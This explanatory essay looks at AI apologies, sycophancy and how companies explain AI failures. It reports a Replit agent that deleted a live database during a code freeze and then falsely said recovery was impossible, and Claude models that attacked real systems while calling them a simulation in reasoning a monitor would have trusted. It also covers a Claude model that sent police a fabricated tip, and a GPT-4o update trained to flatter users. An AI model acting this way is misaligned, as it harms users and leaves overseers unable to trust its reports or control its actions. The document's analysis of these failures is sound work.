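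Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, measured this in 14 language models. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each answer, the researchers sent the model an objection from a fixed set of templates. They disputed the facts, the evidence or the model's competence, or claimed that the answer contradicted established knowledge, that the model should not give advice, or that its advice could do harm. Each objection had a mild, a medium and a strong version, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Not every objection suits every question, and the design produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies.

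The models agreed with the user, praised her or apologised in 85% of replies, and pushed back openly in 2%. Yet they kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. In one exchange, the user objected when the model said the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model told her she was right, repeated that the wall fell in 1989, and apologised for the error.

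Apologies appeared in 32.7% of all replies. The models kept their claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and in 68.1% of those without. Per 1,000 replies, this gives:

| | Claim kept | Claim changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 192 | 135 | 327 |
| No apology | 458 | 215 | 673 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

An apology accompanied 135 of the 350 changed claims (38.6%) and 192 of the 650 unchanged ones (29.5%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, meaning an apology is about 1.3 times as common when the claim has changed as when it hasn't. Multiplying the odds of a changed claim by this ratio gives the odds after an apology. Before reading the reply, a user of these models should put the chance of a changed claim at 35%, or odds of 0.54. An apology raises the odds to 0.70, which is a chance of 41%. A starting chance of 50% would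 rise to 57%, and one of 10% would rise to 13%. In the earlier example of the classifier that might have been updated, a single right answer multiplied the odds by four.

The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because random labelling mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are. A language model labelled the replies. On a sample of 320, it agreed with a human annotator about apologies 97% of the time, but about what had happened to the claim only 71% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other on the second question 69% of the time, because it is hard to say when a claim has been softened.

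The ratio also combines models that behave very differently. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept the claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped it more than half the time. Models differ even more in how often they drop a claim overall, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B. For a user, the model's name would be a much better predictor than its apology of whether an answer has changed. The differences between models did not correspond to their general capability.

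The strength of the user's objection had a clearer effect on apologies. The models apologised after 22.5% of mild objections, 33.1% of medium ones and 42.4% of strong ones, but Alnasser and colleagues report no matching increase in revised claims. The researchers applied the templates without regard to whether an answer was right, so strong objections were no more likely to be justified than mild ones, and the models apologised more because the wording was harsher.

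A user can often see whether the answer has changed, especially when it is as short as a year. An apology is more likely to mislead her when the reply is long, such as a revised page of legal advice, because she would have to compare every paragraph. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake the apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. They didn't test this on people, but online shoppers in Konopka and Wiesche's study reported more trust in a chatbot after a simple apology.

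### When giving way is the mistake

Keeping a claim is a fault only if the claim was wrong, and Alnasser and colleagues didn't score this for most of the replies. They did check the models' first answers to the factual questions. Two other language models judged 95.5% and 96.6% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with their verdicts. So when a model kept a factual claim, it was nearly always right to do so, and any apology for getting the claim wrong was inaccurate.

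This limits how reliably an apology indicates an error. Suppose that 4% of a model's factual answers are wrong, and that it apologises every time a user challenges a wrong answer and 30% of the time she challenges a right one. If she challenged 1,000 answers at random, it would apologise for 40 wrong ones and 288 right ones, so only 12% of its apologies would follow an actual mistake. The share is probably higher in practice, because users seldom object at random. Someone who has just seen a different date on the tax office's website has a good reason to object, and that reason should lower her trust in the first answer much more than the model's apology should.

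The explanations and advice have no such score, and for advice the right response is often unclear. One user in the study had migraines three or four times a week and asked about medicines. When told that the advice could cause real harm, two models apologised and referred her to a professional. One told her that migraines this frequent need a professional assessment, and the other that it was not authorised to give medical advice. Both replies count as dropping the original claim, but only the first based the referral on her symptoms. The models referred users to a doctor, lawyer or other authority in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions.

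A model that gives up a correct answer because the user objects is being sycophantic, and it does more harm than one that apologises and keeps its answer, since the user may leave with a false belief. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. They also cite two studies from 2025 in which models changed position and became less accurate as the pressure continued over several turns. The models Alnasser and colleagues tested replaced a claim far less often. Newer models may be steadier, but the comparison is loose because this study counted softened and withdrawn claims separately and each model faced only one objection.

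*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation from 2023 or earlier in which a student insisted on a wrong answer to a question about null hypotheses. Over about 15 turns, ChatGPT reversed itself three times and ended up agreeing with the student. Later, it wrongly rejected a valid variable name in the programming language R. When the student pointed this out, ChatGPT responded as if the correction were praise and thanked the student. Roughly a hundred turns after the exchange about null hypotheses, the student told ChatGPT three times that it was wrong about a malformed file name, and this time it kept to the correct answer.

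The student could not have told from the tone of these replies which of them to believe. She could check by asking the model the original question again in a new conversation, without her objection. If it gives its first answer again, her insistence probably caused the reversal. A stronger check is to ask for a reason or source she can look up, because then she doesn't have to rely on the apology or on the consistency of the model's answers.

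### Sorry before the next move

A model's answer shows whether it has changed its claim, but apologies between people usually concern future conduct. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that apologise go on to behave better. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means looking after themselves at the other's expense. In the standard version, both players receive 2 penalty points if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

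The players were two copies of the same model. The researchers told them how the last round had gone, for instance that the first player had defected while the second cooperated. Each copy then decided whether to apologise and, if it did, wrote a message of up to 30 words. Each saw the other's decision before choosing its next move. In the first experiment, apologising carried no penalty, and in most games the players also received an invented account of an earlier round. In the second experiment, a player that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points.

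The four models differed in when they apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised just as readily when its partner had exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 was in between, and its apologies depended heavily on what had happened before. After a one-sided defection, it apologised in about 70% of games if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23% if it alone had.

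The next table covers the case where the first player had defected and its partner had not, which is when an apology is most clearly called for.

| Model | Cooperated after a free apology | Partner cooperated | Games with compensation | Cooperated after compensating | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
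| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always did what their apologies implied. But they apologised almost every time after defecting, so a partner couldn't use an apology to tell whether they would cooperate in a particular game. The partner could rely on the model's record instead. Ho describes a similar situation, in which apologies become uninformative because everyone apologises, but here both models were also trustworthy.

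Claude's apologies predicted that it was more likely to cooperate. After a one-sided defection, it cooperated in 73% of the games in which it apologised, compared with 41% of those in which it did not. Mistral's apologies sometimes predicted the opposite. When both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of games after apologising, compared with 94% when it had not apologised. When Mistral's partner had exploited it and Mistral knew nothing of any earlier round, both players apologised all 30 times and then defected every time.

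Claude's apologies were not more credible when it also compensated its partner, contrary to what the signalling account predicts. Both players cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which Claude gave compensation and in 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised, although with so few games the difference could be due to chance. Gemini cooperated in all 30 games, so whether it compensated its partner did not predict its next move. Its partner, however, cooperated in all 8 games with compensation and in only 4 of the 22 without. People also responded well to a robot that compensated them, but the players here were language models. Giving up points may not have been a real sacrifice for them, because the points had no further effect on the game, which ended after the next move.

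Some of the broken promises look more like confusion than bad faith. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B. In one game, Claude apologised, took over two of its partner's points and proposed that both should play Option A from then on to avoid losses. Both did, and so both defected. In all 30 games of the second experiment where its partner had exploited it, Mistral also recommended Option A in its explanations, using the language of rebuilding trust, and it played Option A every time. A partner could have predicted these moves by reading the proposals literally, but would have been misled by the friendly words alone.

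Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that they found associations, not effects, because each model chose when to apologise and how much to pay. They also paired each model only with a copy of itself. A more basic limitation is that a player that apologises for defecting can decide to cooperate next time, whereas a chatbot that apologises for a wrong date can't get the next one right just by deciding to. In the terms of Kim and colleagues, defecting resembles an integrity violation, while most errors in answers are competence violations. A model that kept every promise in the game could therefore still repeat a factual error after apologising for it.

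### Students who came back

Even an uninformative apology may affect what users do. Ammari and colleagues studied 36 American undergraduates who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted the messages into 42 kinds and tested which ones predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the following week. Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in apologies was associated with about 31 more interactions the next week, compared with 18 for applying a theory, the strongest predictor among the tasks. Statements by ChatGPT that it could not do something were associated with about 12 fewer interactions.

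Ammari and colleagues use the term "repair gratification" for the satisfaction of having a broken exchange put right, beyond that of receiving the correct answer. In their example, a student asked ChatGPT how many of four statements about automata, a kind of abstract machine, were true. ChatGPT marked three as true but gave the total as two. When the student pointed out the mismatch, ChatGPT apologised and corrected the number. The student, who could easily verify the correction, thanked it and moved on.

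The figures don't show that apologies bring students back, because a student with a demanding assignment sends more messages, receives more apologies, and may still be working on the assignment a week later. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Apologies were also not among the significant predictors in their second analysis of how long students kept using ChatGPT. The researchers who randomly assigned apologies to Uber riders found no benefit from words alone. Late rides and wrong answers are different failures, but the Uber result is a reason to doubt that the apology by itself explains why the students returned.

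Ammari and colleagues also counted every apology the same way. In one 91-turn conversation about faulty code, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns but never produced a working version, and the student gave up. For this reason, they advise designers not to make apologies more frequent. They conclude that students keep using ChatGPT when an apology comes with a correction. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it with their model because they didn't record which apologies came with corrections.

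Continued use is a poor measure of whether a student trusts ChatGPT the right amount. The student who checked the total had good reason to return, but the one who talked ChatGPT into a wrong answer about null hypotheses may have returned too, and would have been better off trusting it less. A developer that judged apologies by how many users came back the next week would count both returns as successes.

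### Can a chatbot's apology be more than words?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that looking for information in these apologies misses a deeper problem, which is that a chatbot can't apologise at all. They give two main reasons. First, apologising is an act performed by speaking, like an umpire calling a player out, and it requires a speaker with beliefs about itself. In their view, a chatbot that produces the word "I" has only learned how people use it. Second, apologies repair relationships between parties who can hold each other to account and commit themselves to change. If a chatbot happens to do better after apologising, they argue, this doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to do so.

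They reject the reply that users can simply pretend a chatbot is sorry, arguing that this leads only to further fictions about the chatbot. By contrast, people may sensibly treat a chatbot's statements as if someone had asserted them, because this tells them something about the world that they can check. In the same way, people can find a region of the sky by looking above Orion's belt, whether or not a hunter is there.

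But they allow an exception. A chatbot's apologies would carry information about the world if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had made none. This condition can be tested, and the models that Alnasser and colleagues studied came nowhere near meeting it. They apologised more often as users became harsher, and often apologised for answers that were almost certainly right.

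*AI apology*, the review mentioned earlier, starts instead from three functions of an apology: to comfort the person harmed, to reaffirm the standard that was broken, and to inform her so that she can adjust her trust and expectations. Its list of twelve components includes a stated intention to improve, an offer to make up for the harm, and following through on both. In its example, a waiter looking at his phone spills coffee over a customer's book. He explains what happened, replaces the book and puts the phone away. The customer can see that the cause of the accident is gone, so she doesn't need to know how sorry he feels.

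Five of the review's six authors had already proposed a way to build this into a machine. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe a system that detects when it has behaved in a way the user did not want, apologises, and then adapts its later actions to the user's preferences. An apology from such a system would predict a change because the same process produces both. The design doesn't require anyone to be sorry, so it leaves that objection unanswered, but it does answer the objection that the apology carries no information, provided that the system really adapts and doesn't apologise when it has nothing to correct.

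The two positions differ on whether to call the result an apology, but share the view that it is useful to a user only if it reflects real faults and real changes. For example, if a user says a chatbot got a filing date wrong, the chatbot could look the date up again before replying, apologise only if the first date was wrong, and name the mistake so that the user can check related answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their models similar guidance. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes and take ownership of them, but without excessive anxiety or self-reproach. It also lists honesty about one's mistakes among the standards of a good professional. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025. Under this rule,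 the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

Anthropic's rule covers what a model should do after it makes an error, while OpenAI's applies whether or not the model was wrong. A model that followed both would correct a wrong date and admit the mistake, but would keep saying that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 however angrily the user objected. Alnasser and colleagues scored correctness only for facts, and a model that withdraws its advice may be doing the right thing, so the replies they collected don't show how well either company's models meet this standard. The replies do show that models from the same company can differ widely. When users disputed a fact, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than its own average, while the company's smaller model, Haiku 4.5, was among the most likely to let the user decide what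 was true.

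## How two real AI failures were explained and fixed

When an AI product fails in public, its users may get one explanation from the model, another from the company, and a changed product they can test for themselves. All three happened in July 2025, after Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database. Three months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and explained the mistake twice within a week.

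### The deleted database

Replit offers an AI agent that writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using it under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to keep the agent from changing his live system. On 18 July 2025, he posted on X that the agent had deleted the live system's database. Tom's Hardware reports that the database held thousands of entries.

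When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked in response to empty queries and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval (Fortune, 2025). It also told him that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then wrote in a post that "the rollback did work" (reproduced by LatestLY).

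| What the agent told Lemkin | How it held up |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the data | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| It had panicked at empty queries | Lemkin had no way to check this from the conversation |
| Nobody could restore the database | False |

Lemkin had some reason to doubt the claim about recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also undoes database changes. The guide says this applies to the "development environment", where users build and test their software, so it didn't show whether a rollback would restore live data, but it was a good reason to try one.

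The false claim probably lowered Lemkin's trust in the service. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin, thinking the data was gone for good, said he "will never trust @Replit again". According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he was using it again on 19 July, though with less enthusiasm. He returned to it much sooner than his statement would suggest, perhaps because the loss was smaller than the agent had told him. His posts don't show what Replit's other users did.

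### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this should never be possible. He thus placed the fault in the design of the service, which let an agent working on unfinished software reach live data. SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback. Lemkin had made the same complaint, writing that a service has to keep its preview, staging and production systems apart.

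Separating the databases reduces the loss when an agent disobeys an instruction. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one session out of 500, and losing the live data would cost $50,000. The average loss is then $100 a session. If the agent can reach only a test copy that costs $500 to restore, the average loss is $1. A user would have good reason to use the agent more, even though she should expect it to disobey just as often.

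She can also test this change herself. She could put a dummy record in both databases, ask the agent to delete it from the development copy, and check that the live one is still there. She could also try a rollback before anything goes wrong. The refund gave Lemkin no such evidence of how the agent would behave in the next session.

### What the agent's explanation was good for

Lemkin needed to know which tasks to supervise in future. Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks, ten of which touch live data, and the agent does serious damage in two of those ten. If she learns that tasks touching live data are the dangerous ones, she can check those ten and catch both errors. If she instead believes that the agent goes wrong when a query comes back empty, which happens in a random ten of the 100 tasks, she will check those ten and catch only 0.2 errors on average. That is no better than checking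 ten random tasks without any explanation, and she may feel safer about the other 90 than she did before she heard one.

An agent's explanation, like an AI adviser's excuse, helps a user decide how much to trust the agent only if the explanation is true and identifies where the agent is likely to fail again. The Replit agent also described its error as a "catastrophic failure of judgment", which may be fair but doesn't tell the user what to check.

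A detailed confession can be just as unhelpful. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list shows that the agent could state the rules afterwards, but not why it broke them or whether it will follow them next time. The deleted backups are more informative because they show that a backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it too.

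### A developer that believed its model

A model's stated reasoning can also mislead its developers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its reasoning, Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

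In between, Anthropic had tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. Its main concern was a model called Claude Mythos 5, which had written again and again that it was in a simulation. The researchers used four methods:

- **Rerunning the model with altered evidence.** They restarted it from points in the original record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
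- **Showing the evidence to fresh copies.** Other copies of Mythos 5 saw single pieces of the evidence without what had come before. They were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.
- **Asking follow-up questions.** The model's answers were inconsistent. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.
- **Examining its internal activity.** This gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

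If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

The same method can also support a model's account. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its assumption about permission therefore seemed to affect its behaviour, unlike the belief that Mythos 5 professed.

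These tests covered only a few incidents, and Anthropic was investigating its own models, though it has also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong even though the company had its models' full written reasoning, far more than Lemkin had. It also found that an automated monitor that reads this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation would have led the monitor to rule out real harm.

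Anthropic found that more alignment training, which is meant to improve a model's conduct, reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. The company thinks this may explain part of the improvement in its newer models. However, the test measures how a model handles evidence while it works, so a model could do better on it and still give a user a poor account of an error afterwards.

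Replit could have tested the panic story in the same way, by rerunning the agent many times from just before the deletion, with the queries returning nothing in half of the runs and ordinary data in the rest. If the agent deleted the database in, say, 30% of runs either way, the empty results would not be the cause. If it did so in 30% of runs with empty results and 2% of the others, its explanation of the trigger would be right, whether or not "panic" is a good word for it. Customers can't run this experiment, so they have to rely on the developer to do it and report the result.

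### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Asking the model would have been even less useful in OpenAI's case, because a sycophantic model may agree that it is flattering its users, or that it isn't, depending on how they ask. The useful explanations of the failure came from the company.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. That night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

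| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Gave answers that were too supportive and insincere | Also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions |
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes in combination, including a new reward based on users' ratings |
| Why OpenAI released it | Not explained | It had no release test for sycophancy, and good user ratings outweighed testers' doubts |
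| Planned changes | Better training, more user testing and more control for users | Behaviour problems can block a release, with sycophancy among the things tested |

The first explanation did not satisfy everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", though he found it notable that OpenAI had published anything. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the explanation sidestepped the main problem and asked when people would be able to understand how the model changes from day to day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and these two reactions don't show what most of them thought.

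### How user ratings could tip the balance

The second explanation is detailed enough for readers to reconstruct how the failure may have happened. In the relevant stage of training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

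Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total score, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
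|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| 40% | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| 55% | 0.635 | 0.720 |

With these invented numbers, any single change that raises the weight by 15 points, from 25% to 40%, looks harmless, but two such changes together reverse the result. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests, like its training, relied too much on users' approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. People's approval of a model's answers is a poor test of whether they should trust those answers, especially if the model has learned to win approval. If OpenAI had used the same ratings to decide whether the flattering model needed repair, it might have concluded that it did not.

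### What ChatGPT's users could check

Restoring the old version gave users better grounds for trust than just telling them about an update, as in the classifier experiment, because what they had learned about the model before 24 April applied again. But that justifies only as much trust as the old version had earned, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

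A user could test the restored model by describing the same weak plan in two new conversations, once as her own and once as a stranger's. If ChatGPT praises the plan only when she presents it as hers, she should discount its praise. She would learn more about how the model treats her kind of question from a few such pairs than from either of OpenAI's explanations.

She has no such test for most of the changes OpenAI promised to make to its procedures. If the company blocks a release because testers have doubts, the public may never hear of it. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the April update in advance and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, which users could check more easily, by reading the next release notes.

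The second explanation also helps users judge where the model might fail again. Someone who reads that the update encouraged impulsive actions knows to get a second opinion before quitting her job on ChatGPT's advice. But both posts are about what OpenAI would do next, and neither advises users to reconsider what ChatGPT told them while the faulty version was running. Such a warning might have been the most useful thing for a person who had made a decision that weekend, because restoring the old model did not correct the advice she already had.

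### Explanations that came late

Users may not believe an explanation if they think the company has been hiding the real cause. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted to performance problems after customers complained about its coding tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that the admission did little to calm them. Some said they had already cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt the company had been gaslighting them. Many suspected Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

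These causes have different consequences for a user. If engineering mistakes caused the problem and Anthropic has corrected them, she can rely on the tool as before. If the company is rationing computing power, the problem should return whenever demand is high, and she could check for this by running the same coding tasks at busy and quiet times of day.

A developer may also be slow to discover a failure. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description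 on the page, although the page contained none.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

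The 72 days suggest that Anthropic was not monitoring its tests well enough, a failure of competence, and that it might have missed other incidents. The nine days are evidence of how open the company is, though it may have needed some of them to find out what had happened. An apology for the false tip would not address either part of the delay.

The tip itself did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The limited harm was partly luck, because if the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days treating it as a real lead. The police's public criticism shows that they were angry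 about the delay, but not how much they now trust Anthropic.

Waiting for a complete explanation would have made the delay longer, but Anthropic's early account of the security tests was partly wrong. A developer can avoid some of this conflict between speed and accuracy by telling the people affected what happened as soon as it knows, and describing its explanation of the cause as provisional until it has tested it. For example, the police could delete the tip without knowing why Claude had invented a witness.

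Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While that restriction holds, models in those evaluations can't send the police another false tip, whatever they do. But the police can't verify the restriction from outside, and they have to take Anthropic's word for when the monitoring is good enough to lift it.

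## Language models compared with therapists at repairing ruptures

Jason Lemkin complained in public when Replit's agent deleted his database, so the company soon knew something was wrong. But when a chatbot lets people down, many just give shorter answers or stop using it. Therapists train to notice this kind of withdrawal, and two studies from late 2026 tested whether language models can notice and repair ruptures.

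### Naming a rupture

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, wrote 21 conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each about five turns long and adapted from the 3RS manual. Fourteen covered the manual's 14 rupture markers, one per conversation, and the other seven each combined two markers. Three language models labelled all 21 conversations, and 22 mental health experts, some still in training, labelled seven each. They first chose among six broad categories and then picked a marker within the category.

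| | Matched the intended category | Matched the exact marker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |

In one conversation, the user tells the chatbot about a fight with her sister, but laughs it off, calls it funny, and adds smiling emojis. The intended marker is a mismatch between what a person says and the feeling she shows, and all three models chose it. One expert saw the same mismatch but thought the user was also avoiding the subject. Another said she might have meant "funny" sarcastically, and that nobody could tell without more context. The scoring gives no credit for that doubt, although a therapist who had it would probably ask the user what she meant, which may be the best response.

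Lee and colleagues warn against treating the models' high scores as evidence of clinical understanding. The study's design supports this warning, because the prompt included the manual's definitions of the markers and the researchers had written the conversations to fit that manual. Matching a cheerful account of a fight to a definition about mismatched feelings requires careful reading, but not necessarily any insight into the user.

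Knowing the manual also helped the experts. The 13 who knew the 3RS moderately or very well matched the intended category in 80.2% of their responses, compared with 63.5% for the nine who knew it slightly or not at all. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference, though they probably should have if the test mainly measured clinical skill.

The intended label may not always have been the best one. One conversation was meant to show a user defending herself against the chatbot, but all seven experts who read it thought she was withdrawing into minimal answers. Another was meant to show a user telling stories to avoid the work, but six experts thought she was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion. The models chose the intended label both times, so if the experts were right, the models' perfect scores include two mistakes.

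Every conversation contained a rupture, so the models never had to decide whether anything was wrong. A therapist has to decide this throughout a session, and one who sees a rupture in every short answer will annoy patients who are just brief. One expert said that a user's minimal replies might be normal for that person.

Lee and colleagues also found that the models justified their labels by quoting single phrases, while the experts drew on the whole conversation and often expressed uncertainty. But the prompt limited the models to one sentence per label, with no other comments, while the experts talked through their answers in a session of about an hour. The models' short, confident reasons are therefore weak evidence of how they reached their answers.

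### What the experts thought of the repairs

The researchers then asked each model to pick one of the manual's ten repair strategies for each conversation and write the chatbot's next reply in one sentence. ChatGPT validated the user's defensive stance in ten of the 21 conversations and invited her thoughts and feelings in seven. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. Claude used eight different strategies, while the other models used five each, and it most often acknowledged the chatbot's contribution to the problem.

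The experts described how they would respond themselves, and between them they used all ten strategies. Part of the difference between the experts and the models comes from the study's design, because a model could choose only one strategy per conversation while an expert could combine several. Also, 22 people are likely to show more variety than one model. The order in which the experts used the strategies is more informative than the number they used. They usually validated the user's experience first, then asked open questions, explained their reasoning or worked out a new plan with her, which a single sentence leaves little room to do.

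The experts rated the models' replies 2.99 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective). Claude scored 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between models was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The best-rated model varied from conversation to conversation.

The most common complaint was that the models offered solutions before users could say what was wrong. In one conversation, the user wanted to give background, but the model kept pressing her to agree to a schedule. Experts also thought the models assumed feelings that users had not expressed and addressed problems only superficially. Several found the wording scripted, and one compared it to a flow chart.

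These complaints match the advice of the therapists Eubanks and colleagues consulted, who put validation and exploration before pressure to change. But early problem-solving can't fully explain the middling scores, because the experts rated Gemini and ChatGPT about equally even though Gemini changed the task far more often than ChatGPT, which mostly validated and invited.

The experts were more positive about the replies as a first step. Several said the replies showed some recognisable good practice and were unlikely to make the rupture worse. The experts disagreed about how much a chatbot should agree with the user. One thought agreement was necessary in the situation she had read, while others warned that it would leave the user's thinking unchallenged. Another said validating a user only after she had complained of insincerity made the chatbot look as if it were "trying to frantically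 repair" the damage.

Nobody rated the experts' own responses, so the models' average of 2.99 doesn't show that they did worse than therapists. A single sentence from a therapist might also have scored about 3. The experts also seem to have known that models wrote the replies. This could have led the eight who had a negative view of AI in counselling to give lower ratings, or those who had expected worse to give higher ones. For a fairer comparison, researchers could mix replies from models and therapists, hide who wrote them, and include some conversations without a rupture.

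### A simulated client who hides the strain

A repair usually takes more than one reply. ALLY, the simulation in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), allows for this by running a whole session of CBT, with one language model playing the client and another the counsellor. A hidden alliance state determines how openly the client engages. The counsellor sees only the client's intake form, the conversation and its own plan and notes, so it has to infer from the client's words that something is wrong.

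Before the session, the program uses the client's profile to work out what she fears a helper will do and which of the counsellor's moves might confirm that fear. It also describes a safe way to make each move. For example, asking for details might hurt a client if the counsellor presses her after she hesitates. The safe way is to explain why details help and let her choose how much to say.

Fixed rules then move the client between four states:

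| State | How the client enters it |
|---|---|
| Intact | She starts here, and returns after a repair |
| Micro rupture | The counsellor partly confirms her fear |
| Major rupture | The counsellor clearly confirms it, or confirms it again during a micro rupture or a repair |
| Repairing | After a major rupture, the counsellor addresses the strain directly, or changes what hurt her while acknowledging it |

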